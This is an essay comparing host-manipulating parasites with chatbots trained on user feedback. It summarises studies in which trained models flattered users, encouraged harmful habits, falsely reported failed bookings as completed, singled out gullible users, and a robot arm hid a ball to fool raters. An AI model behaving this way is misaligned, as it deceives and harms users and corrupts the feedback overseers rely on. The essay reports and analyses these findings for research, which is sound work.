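The lancet fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, is also known for its position in its host's nervous system. Usually one larva lodges near a nerve centre in an ant's head while others form cysts in the abdomen. In the cool of the evening, the ant clamps its jaws on a blade of grass, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. The ant lets go when it warms up, so unlike an ant infected with *Ophiocordyceps*, it may survive to climb again.

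### Eye flukes and cockles

Physical damage to the host might sometimes be enough to help the worm. Larvae of the eye fluke *Diplostomum pseudospathaceum* leave a snail, enter a fish and settle in the lenses of its eyes, where they cause cataracts. Earlier studies had found that infection made fish easier for birds to catch, but not for predatory fish. In *Behavioural mechanisms underlying 'specific' host manipulation by a trophically transmitted parasite*, Seppälä, Karvonen and Valtonen (2012) measured rainbow trout's activity, use of shelter and escape from underwater attacks, and found that infection affected none of them. They concluded that the fluke alters only traits that expose the fish to birds.

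This kind of specificity is usually good evidence of adaptation, but cataracts could produce it without selection. A trout can feel an approaching fish through movements of the water, but it has to see a heron above the surface. A worm in the lens is also fairly well hidden from the immune system, which might be why it settles there. Selection may since have favoured larvae that cloud the lens more. Comparing strains that differ in how much they cloud it could provide evidence of that, but finding that infected fish see badly could not, because they would see badly either way.

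Larvae of the fluke *Curtuteria australis* form cysts in the muscular foot that New Zealand cockles use to dig. With enough cysts, the foot stops working properly and the cockle lies stranded on the surface, where the worm's bird hosts are seven times as likely to eat it. The worm forms cysts only in the foot, although other tissues are available, and Leung et al. (2010) argue from this that it evolved to manipulate the cockle. The argument is reasonable, but the worm might prefer the foot for some other reason.

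Stranding also puts the worms at risk, because fish that cannot host them bite off the tips of exposed feet. These fish are most likely to eat the cysts near the tip, which do the most to stop the cockle digging. Other parasites are also lost to predators that cannot host them, and Jacquin, Mori and colleagues (2014) call such losses "collateral damage" in *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*.

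How much collateral damage a worm can afford depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. Suppose that each month birds eat 1 per cent of the worms in buried cockles, fish eat 1 per cent, and 2 per cent die in some other way. Of the worms that meet one of these ends, a quarter reach a bird:

buried: 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 25 per cent

If stranding makes both birds and fish seven times as successful, the worm does better:

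stranded: 7 / (7 + 7 + 2) = 44 per cent

Fish would have to become 19 times as successful to cancel the advantage, since 7 / (7 + 19 + 2) is again 25 per cent. But if no worms died in other ways, the advantage would disappear once stranding helped fish as much as it helped birds. Manipulation that exposes a host to every predator can therefore still benefit the parasite if most hosts would otherwise die uneaten. In the killifish experiment, dead-end predators probably mattered little, because the estuaries had few fish large enough to eat the killifish.

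### Leucochloridium and Microphallus against Poulin's criteria

The change in the snail is more complex in *Microphallus* than in *Leucochloridium*, because it reverses within a morning. The reported changes in snails infected with *Leucochloridium* are simple shifts in height, exposure to light and movement. The colour, pulsing and move into the tentacles seem to work together, but they are features of the worm. Thomas et al. (2010) point out that most studies measure only one or a few host traits, so the behaviour of both snails may be more complicated than anyone has recorded.

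In both cases, the change fits the worm's needs well. *Leucochloridium* broodsacs, for example, pulse by day, which suits birds that hunt by sight. The evidence is better for *Microphallus*, because researchers compared it with other flukes in the same snail and checked its timing against two kinds of predator. Nobody has done this for *Leucochloridium*, and the field study could not include infected snails whose broodsacs had not yet formed, because such snails look healthy.

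There is no strong evidence that the trait evolved repeatedly in either case. The species of *Leucochloridium* probably inherited their broodsacs from a common ancestor. *Gynaecotyla* seems to move its snails to places useful to the fluke, and other flukes do this too, but researchers would need to reconstruct the flukes' family tree to know whether the effect evolved separately.

The fitness evidence is incomplete for both worms. For *Leucochloridium* it comes mainly from Zeller's captive birds, and for *Microphallus* it comes from where and when ducks feed. Counting the snails eaten, as was done for killifish in the lagoon, would help either case.

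*Leucochloridium* is the more famous worm but the less well tested, partly because its effect seems obvious. A pulsing broodsac looks like a caterpillar, and a film of one bird eating one snail seems to confirm that the worm lures birds. A small snail on a rock in the early morning doesn't suggest a parasite, so Levri had to make comparisons to show that there was anything to explain. The New Zealand snail is also easier to study, because researchers can collect it by the thousand, dissect hundreds at a time, and find other flukes in the same population to use as controls. To study *Leucochloridium* this way, they would have to dissect many apparently healthy amber snails to find the early infections, then watch small birds in dense vegetation for attacks that may be rare.

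## What could play the part of natural selection in an AI system?

A worm could evolve to control where its snail goes because worms leave offspring that resemble them, and some leave more than others. Nothing in a chatbot obviously reproduces in this way. Some of a chatbot's effects on the people who talk to it may still help to explain why it behaves as it does, but only if some process makes behaviours more or less common according to those effects, and training is the obvious candidate.

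### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the model to predict human text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The size of the model's error is called the loss.

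The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings, users' feedback or an automatic check that an answer is correct. Developers often train a second model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning.

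Finally, a company chooses which version to release and what to change in the next one. If it favours versions that people use more, behaviours that keep people talking could become more common even if no training step rewarded them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar possibility for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos someone sees. Even if a company trains such a system only on short-term measures, repeated retraining and tuning could push it towards long-term strategies that increase profits. The paper suggests this but does not demonstrate it. This kind of selection is also likely to be crude, because a company compares far fewer versions than there are training steps and has many reasons for preferring one.

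### Reward and covariance

The simplest rule for reinforcement learning in language models is the policy gradient:

change in parameters = *α* × E[(*R* − *b*) × ∇log *p*]

Here *R* is the reward for a response and *p* is the probability the model gave that response. ∇log *p* is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the response more likely. The baseline *b*, often the average reward, is the number each reward is compared with. E means the average over the responses the model might give, and *α*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The update makes a response more likely if it earns more than the baseline and less likely if it earns less.

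This average is a covariance. Making one response more likely makes others less likely, because probabilities must add up to 1, and the average of ∇log *p* over all possible responses is exactly zero. The product of the averages, which a covariance subtracts, is therefore zero too:

E[(*R* − *b*) × ∇log *p*] = Cov(*R*, ∇log *p*)

The baseline does not change the average, as long as it is the same for every response. The result has the same form as the selection term in Price's equation, with reward in place of the parasite's fitness.

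Suppose that when users say something false, a chatbot agrees 40 per cent of the time and corrects them 60 per cent of the time. Users give agreement an average reward of 0.8 and correction 0.5, so the average reward is 0.62. If we count agreement as 1 and correction as 0, the covariance between reward and agreement is:

0.4 × 0.8 − 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.072

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives the rule for a system that has one parameter for each option. For the parameter that controls agreement, ∇log *p* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when the chatbot agrees and −0.4 when it doesn't. The average is therefore:

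0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.072

With a learning rate of 1, a single update would raise the rate of agreement from 40 to about 43 per cent, and further updates would raise it until the chatbot almost always agreed. If the two options were instead two kinds of worm that left an average of 0.8 and 0.5 offspring, the first kind would also become more common, but faster, going from 40 to 52 per cent in one generation.

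In a real language model, many responses share the same parameters, so a change in one behaviour affects others and this simple calculation is no longer exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation. They treat every possible prompt-answer pair as a member of a population, and define its fitness as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Price's equation then gives the change in the average level of any trait, such as flattery. The second term, which accounts for differences between parents and offspring, is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

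In the example, agreement spreads because users like it. If they had rewarded correction equally, the covariance would be zero and agreement would not become more common. The effect on the person giving the reward therefore helps explain the chatbot's behaviour, although the rule doesn't represent any aim or any belief about the user.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, describe a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a ball. The arm came to block the camera's view of the ball with its hand, which made it look as if it had succeeded. The reward depended on what people believed they had seen, so training strengthened a movement that misled them. If the arm sometimes put its hand there by chance, that would have been enough to start the process.

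If a second model predicts the ratings, training can reward responses that no person has seen. Training then favours whatever behaviour raises the predicted rating. That behaviour's effect on people explains why training favoured it only as far as the predictions reflect how earlier raters reacted.

### By-products of training

A chatbot's behaviour can also influence people even though training did not favour it for that effect. Novels and web pages contain examples of manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues consider imitating such text the simplest way a language model could come to manipulate people. Predicting a fraudster's next sentence well lowers a model's loss, whether or not the sentence would deceive anyone. The sentence may be common in human writing because it works on people, so it could have a history of selection, but that selection would have taken place among people rather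 than in the model's training.

Habits can also spread from one task to another. Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, which the user attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and trained some models with no suggestions. They then gave each model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answers changed with the suggestion.

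Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, while models in the other conditions were almost unaffected by wrong suggestions. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over training was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion always determines the answer.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait like the models' deference a hitchhiker, because training amplified it although the reward did not target it. Training favoured following suggestions because doing so often produced the right answer, and the reward did not depend on whether anyone felt pleased or flattered. The models' deference to people who were wrong was a by-product of that habit. The place where a caterpillar dies may be a by-product of *egt* in the same way.

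The experiment is limited as evidence about chatbots because the model was tiny by current standards and following a hint in arithmetic is a narrow form of sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Soubki and colleagues note that their equation accounts for past changes but cannot forecast the course of training. As in biology, a positive covariance doesn't show which effect of the behaviour was responsible. Deferring to the user increases together with reward in both the arithmetic experiment and the example of agreement, but only in the example of agreement does it increase because it pleases people.

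Training can also produce by-products less closely related to the task. Soubki and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and others in which training a model in one narrow undesirable behaviour led to much broader undesirable behaviour outside the training task. A chatbot could become manipulative in this way even if training never rewarded manipulation.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

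To describe manipulation that an AI system's designers had not intended, Carroll and colleagues proposed four axes along which definitions of manipulation can differ. The first is whether the system has an incentive to influence people, meaning that doing so raises its reward or lowers its loss in training. The second is intent, which they define as behaviour that can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. The third is covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and the fourth is harm, whether the influence leaves them worse off.

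The comparison with parasites mainly addresses incentives. A worm has no intent, and covertness does not arise as a question because a snail cannot consent. Some biologists do consider harm. Jensen and colleagues, for example, count a change as manipulation only if it reduces the host's fitness. But a chatbot that wastes someone's time or gives them false beliefs may harm them without affecting how many children they have. Deciding what counts as harm to a person also involves values. Carroll and colleagues point out that a news recommender changes its users' beliefs when it informs them, which is usually a benefit.

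Their definition of an incentive is in one respect too broad for the comparison with natural selection. Under it, a model has an incentive to copy a fraudster's sentence because copying lowers the training loss, even though the sentence's effect on a reader plays no part. A narrower definition, which they take from earlier work on causal diagrams, avoids this problem. Researchers draw a diagram of what affects what in the training set-up, and there is an incentive to control something if a path leads from the system's actions through that thing to its reward. When users rate a chatbot, a path leads from its response through the user's reaction to the reward, but when a model learns to predict text, no path passes through a reader.

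An incentive of this kind shows that training could favour a behaviour, but not that it did. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little data or training. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that would have been associated with high reward did not increase if none of the available answers had it. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of a system with random parameters, which might do so by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

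The period over which training adds up rewards also affects which behaviours it favours. A recommender system cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but one trained to maximise reward over many steps could gain from changing its users gradually. A reward for each reply might favour flattery, while a reward for how long users keep returning could favour making them dependent.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both requiring intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, but a definition that ignores it would count a harmful act that a system tried once while exploring its options. Asking about the history of selection deals with this second problem fairly well. An act then counts only if it became common because of its effect, which excludes an act tried once but includes one that a system repeats because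 raters rewarded it.

Franklin and colleagues used incentives, intent and covertness to suggest definitions for the EU's AI Act. They judge intent by behaviour, so a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. They were discussing the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which covered manipulative techniques "with the objective to or the effect of" distorting people's behaviour. The words "or the effect of" require no intention to distort behaviour, although the same clause required the techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. Franklin and colleagues also doubt that manipulation must be covert, because someone can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it.

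### Can there be selection without reproduction?

Critics of the comparison with parasites argue that training is the wrong sort of process. Natural selection acts on parents and offspring, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters. A company may copy the finished model onto thousands of computers, but the copies are identical, so there are no differences among them for selection to act on. The critics conclude that everything a model does is a by-product.

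A model has no offspring during training, so whether its behaviours are all by-products depends on whether selection requires offspring. One argument is that the mathematics of selection does not require them. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts with a population of parameter sets, each with a frequency, and uses Price's equation to calculate how their average changes. As the sets become more alike, the population shrinks towards a single set, and the covariance between parameters and fitness becomes an ordinary gradient. Natural selection and gradient descent are then two cases of one equation.

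Some training methods lie between the two. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) describes a policy gradient method that draws candidate parameters at random from a distribution, scores each candidate, and moves the distribution towards the better ones before drawing the next generation. This method is closely related to evolution strategies, a family of algorithms inspired by natural selection.

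This reply is weaker than it looks, because Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, not a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Price's equation would apply just as well to stones on a beach, where the average hardness rises as soft stones wear away, though nobody thinks the stones are hard in order to survive the waves.

Philosophers have a more direct reply, because some already hold that learning can give a behaviour a function. On the selected effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Flattening snow is not a function of a fox's paws, because selection did not favour them for that effect. In the 1980s Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's founders, argued that learning by trial and error is also a selection process. If a rat presses a lever, gets food and presses it again, she regards the later press as a copy of the earlier one. Fred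 Dretske also held that learning can create functions. On his account, learning can put an internal state in control of a movement because of what that state indicates about the world.

The philosopher Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, goes further and drops the requirement of copying. He holds that a trait can acquire a function if one of its effects caused it to persist while alternatives did not. His main example is connections between nerve cells. If a kitten cannot see through one eye, the connections that serve the other eye displace those that serve the blind one. The surviving connections did not reproduce, but they persisted because they carried visual information, so carrying it is their function.

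In a later article, Garson gives an example much closer to chatbots. An infant learns that a piercing cry is more likely than a milder one to get its father's attention, so it makes a habit of the piercing cry. On Garson's theory, the function of that cry is to attract the father, whether or not the infant understands why it works. Likewise, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users would have the function of pleasing them if it replaced the habit of correcting them because users rewarded agreement.

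But Garson offers his theory for biological functions, not for those of artefacts such as chatbots. He accepts that it might extend to some social institutions, but extending it to chatbots still needs an argument, which his own reasoning may supply. He accepts the traditional theory because it separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction, and he thinks his broader theory does the same without an arbitrary restriction. Training by user feedback seems to meet these conditions too, since the habit of agreeing is there because it pleased people, and it can fail to please a particular user.

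The stones are harder to exclude. Garson originally did so by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, which stones eroding separately on a beach don't do. The philosopher Schulte then imagined rocks that do, because they smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Conley proposed rocks in a tumbler. Garson concedes that answering Schulte requires a substantive revision of the theory. A chatbot's possible responses do compete, since one can become more probable only if others become less so, but competition may not be enough to give them functions if it would also give functions to rocks in a tumbler.

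Conley would keep the requirement of reproduction and use Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. An effect is a thing's direct function if the thing's ancestors were copied because they had that effect. A thing has a derived function if something with a direct function produced it as a way of carrying out that function. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* Garson's complaint that Millikan's theory cannot give functions to behaviours that reinforcement has selected. Derived functions are meant to fill such gaps.

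The choice between the two theories affects whether flattery counts as a malfunction. Suppose a chatbot's functions derive from what its training procedure is for, and developers use the procedure to produce helpful answers. Flattery that wins high ratings without helping anyone is then a malfunction. On Garson's theory, winning those ratings is the flattery's function. Another critic, Fagerberg, objects that Garson's theory allows conflicting functions. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food but acquired the function of pursuing cocaine through learning. Garson accepts this as an interesting consequence. Similarly, a chatbot could have a designed function of informing people and a learned function of pleasing them.

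The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a chatbot's behaviours are adaptations in Darwin's sense, but it does not show that they are all side effects in the sense that matters for influence on users. We can still ask whether a chatbot would agree as often if agreement had not pleased the people who rewarded it, and the answer does not depend on what philosophers decide about rocks. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of a worm, but AI researchers can, in principle, answer this question by training the same model again with a reward that does not depend on users' reactions.

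### Who benefits?

A parasite that manipulates its host gains offspring. Carroll and colleagues note that some definitions of manipulation between people also require a benefit to the manipulator, and one definition for language models requires that the person's response benefit the AI system. It is hard to say what that benefit would be. A reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters, and it need not be good for the model.

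The parameters are the nearest thing a model has to genes, but when a model earns a high reward, the training procedure slightly changes its parameters instead of preserving them. A worm that reaches a duck, by contrast, leaves worms like itself. The parameters might benefit after release, if a popular model runs on more computers and the company builds the next version from it. It would then be reasonable to call a model a parasite if it gained copies in ways that harmed its users. But the company would make the copies, and it could retire a popular model at any time.

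The developer benefits more clearly, through subscriptions and data. If a chatbot keeps people talking against their own interests and the company profits, the company is exploiting them and the chatbot is its instrument, more like the broodsac of the parasitic worm *Leucochloridium* than like the worm itself. Calling the company a parasite would then be using the word as an ordinary insult. The chatbot would not be the developers' extended phenotype either, because its success does not make their genes more common. Dawkins gave the same reason for not counting buildings as part of an architect's extended phenotype.

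Users may also benefit from a system's influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. Biologists call a relationship in which both sides gain a mutualism, so it would be a mistake to call this system a parasite, even if training selected its influence on students in the same way it might select flattery. Evidence that training selected an influence is therefore not evidence that the influence is harmful.

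Dawkins held that adaptations benefit replicators, not the organisms that carry them. Training makes certain habits more common, such as agreeing with the user. On that view, the habit is the counterpart of the parasite's gene, and the model only carries it. But a habit stored in a model's parameters does not pass from one user to the next the way a worm passes from a snail to a duck. Each user meets it because the company serves everyone the same model.

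## Which AI behaviours that influence users look selected, and which look like side effects?

Researchers can adapt the tests biologists use to tell selected effects from side effects, and run experiments on models to find out whether a behaviour became more common because of how people reacted to it.

Researchers can do the equivalent of an infection experiment by training two copies of one model, one with the suspected reward and one without it. The copies start out identical, so any difference between them must have arisen during the experiment, whereas snails collected from a lake may already have differed. The second copy also needs training, with a reward that doesn't depend on people's reactions, because almost any further training can change how a model behaves. Finnerty and colleagues took the same precaution when they gave a deworming drug to toads that had no worms.

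For AI systems, the equivalent of the predation test is to check whether the behaviour raises the reward. Researchers compare the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without the behaviour. The scores have to come from the reward used to train the model. If users like a reply but the developer never trains on their ratings, their approval doesn't select for the behaviour, just as being eaten by a fish doesn't help a worm that matures only in ducks.

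Researchers can apply the timing test to AI by comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model that its developer saves during training. If a behaviour is present before people's reactions affect the reward, those reactions did not create it, though they may have strengthened it later.

For AI systems, the convergence test compares separately trained models. It is the least reliable of the tests carried over from biology, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. Two such models may behave alike because they inherited the behaviour from a common source, as the species of *Leucochloridium* probably did.

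### Training on simulated users

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to developers, which makes them an attractive source of reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines which behaviours training on such ratings might favour. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of training on these ratings, the updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

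The researchers used four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and wanted encouragement. In the second, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and might rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

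At the start, the model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged the therapy users' habits and told other users that failed bookings had gone through. It left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with political views, however extreme. These behaviours grew stronger as training went on. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

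At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. In real therapy, many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers then gave most users a background that suggested independence and a few a background that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Only those few rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. It still did so when their backgrounds did not say they were gullible.

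Suppose that 98 per cent of users give a thumbs-up only to good advice, and the other 2 per cent only to encouragement. To get a thumbs-up from everyone, a model must tell the two groups apart and give each the reply it prefers. Doing so gains only 2 percentage points over giving everyone good advice, but the whole gain comes from conversations the model can recognise, so ratings from the other 98 per cent of users do little to discourage the behaviour.

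The targeting is better evidence of selection than the harmful replies alone. Further training can weaken a model's safety training, which would be a general side effect, like illness in an infected animal. But a model damaged this way should be harmful to all users. This one was harmful only where harm earned a reward, much as snails infected with *Microphallus* are exposed when ducks feed and hidden when fish feed. Some of the harm was still a by-product, because behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others where no reward had favoured it.

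### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues found that mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had another language model read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

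In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This suggests that training favoured any behaviour that avoided a bad rating. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

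Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language often barely changed after training, and not at all for the therapy model that targeted 2 per cent of users. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy model less harmful, so a developer relying on these tests could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and sometimes described deceiving users for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answer. The evidence for selection doesn't depend on that reasoning, since we know what was rewarded and can see which behaviours became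 common.

### What simulated users cannot show

The experiment shows that this kind of training can select for manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real people would. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same model that Williams and colleagues had started training from, so training may have selected replies that please that model rather than people. They also call the reward for harmful actions in the advice setting unrealistic.

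The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. A real traveller would eventually find out that there was no ticket, and might then complain or stop using the chatbot, but the simulated traveller had already given a thumbs-up. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, the training became too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. We therefore don't know whether delayed consequences would discourage manipulation or reward subtler forms of it.

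Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead those raters when answering factual and coding questions. The raters were probably harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answers.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company had added users' ratings to its training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI did not want. On the night of 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

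OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed, among other things, how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

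Users' ratings may have rewarded agreement and so made it more common. Or the model may already have had a tendency to agree, which the main reward suppressed until that reward counted for less. Users' approval selected the behaviour only in the first case, though both causes may have contributed. OpenAI could separate them by retraining the update with the ratings replaced by an equally weighted signal unrelated to users' approval. OpenAI describes no such experiment in its account, and calls its explanation an early assessment.

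The release decision gives clearer evidence of selection. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it because of those positive signals. So users' approval helped this version to spread, whatever had made it sycophantic. It lasted only a few days, because the company then judged the behaviour by other standards.

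### Does agreement earn more reward?

In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the researchers worked out when training with a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, makes agreement more common. Their exact result has the form of Price's equation:

change in rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, *w*) / mean *w*, where *w* = exp(*β* × *r*)

*A* is 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, *r* is the reward, and *β* measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose again that a chatbot agrees with false statements 40 per cent of the time, and agreement earns 0.8 and correction 0.5. With *β* at 1, agreement rises to 47 per cent, and with *β* at 5 it rises to 75 per cent. If the chatbot had started at 1 per cent, a *β* of 5 would raise agreement only to 4 per cent. As in biology, selection has little effect when there is little variation.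 The formula assumes that training finds the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model, which real training only approximates.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether agreement gets higher reward, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first one. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions.

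They then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The researchers had sorted the questions into these two groups using another model's responses, so the method did not guarantee this result. However, the agreeing and correcting responses came from models instructed to agree or correct, and may also have differed in tone or confidence.

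These results are evidence of selection both for and against sycophancy. On most of the questions, the reward favoured correcting the user, but a chatbot was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. A large reward for agreement on a minority of questions could outweigh a small reward for correction on the rest, but the researchers did not test whether this explains the increase.

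Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers. Developers could test this by having both the people who asked the questions and strangers rate the same answers.

### Deference that came before the reward

Ratings can't explain a sycophantic tendency that exists before anyone rates a response. Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models, which have only learned to predict text, are sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, from base models to released chatbots, and found that the earlier studies had been measuring two different behaviours.

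The first is deference to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without such a claim and read off the probability it assigned to each option. Counting how often the answer changes can mislead, because a model that starts out very sure may be influenced without changing its answer. They therefore calculated how far the claim moved the model, which they called the push:

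push = ln(*p*ₒ / *p*ₛ) without the claim − ln(*p*ₒ / *p*ₛ) with it

Here *p*ₒ is the probability of the model's own answer and *p*ₛ that of the suggested one. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested answer 15 per cent, while a chatbot gives them 96 and 1 per cent. A claim with a push of 2 divides each model's odds in favour of its own answer by about 7.4, so the base model changes its answer and the chatbot does not. Later training made the models much surer of their answers, so they changed them less often without being any less open to influence.

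All the base models already deferred to claims, and they deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons of this kind and checked whether each went the same way in a base model and in the chatbot made from it. Across all the models and four sets of questions, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Later training changed the size of the effects much more than their order.

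This deference looks like a by-product of learning to predict text, in which a claim attributed to an expert is often a good guide to what comes next. Part of it is a cruder response to the mention of an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't claim that B is correct, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Like Starks's nylon filaments, this sentence is a control that shows how much of the response needs no social explanation. The rest of the deference can help a user, since a chatbot should give more weight to a specialist than to an unreliable stranger.

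### Giving way to an objection

The second behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released chatbots gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest ones. When the user named another answer instead, the post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases overall. Several of them gave up firm answers nearly as often as loose ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

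We would expect this timing if users' approval had selected the behaviour, but the results at different checkpoints complicate that explanation. Developers usually train a base model to imitate example conversations, then train it on preferences, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. In the Tülu 3 family of models, giving way was most common after the imitation stage and preference training reduced it, so preferences cannot explain how it began there. It may have come from examples in which a polite assistant accepts correction, though the researchers did not identify the cause. In OLMo 2, giving way increased at every stage.

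Base models are also hard to test in conversation because they haven't been trained for it. The base version of OLMo 2 stopped giving usable answers after the objection, so the researchers left it out. The base version of Llama 3.1 abandoned about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, so the behaviour is at least partly present before later training. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and larger systems that reason before answering may behave differently.

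### Sycophancy from neutral data

Preference training can also produce sycophancy without rewarding it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model gave in 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent after it.

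The preferred responses did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones, so the obvious explanation does not hold. About 6 per cent of each group agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred one 10.6 per cent of the time. Only 11 examples in the set involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them.

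Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that had written the responses. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected response. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on this half alone gave way 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

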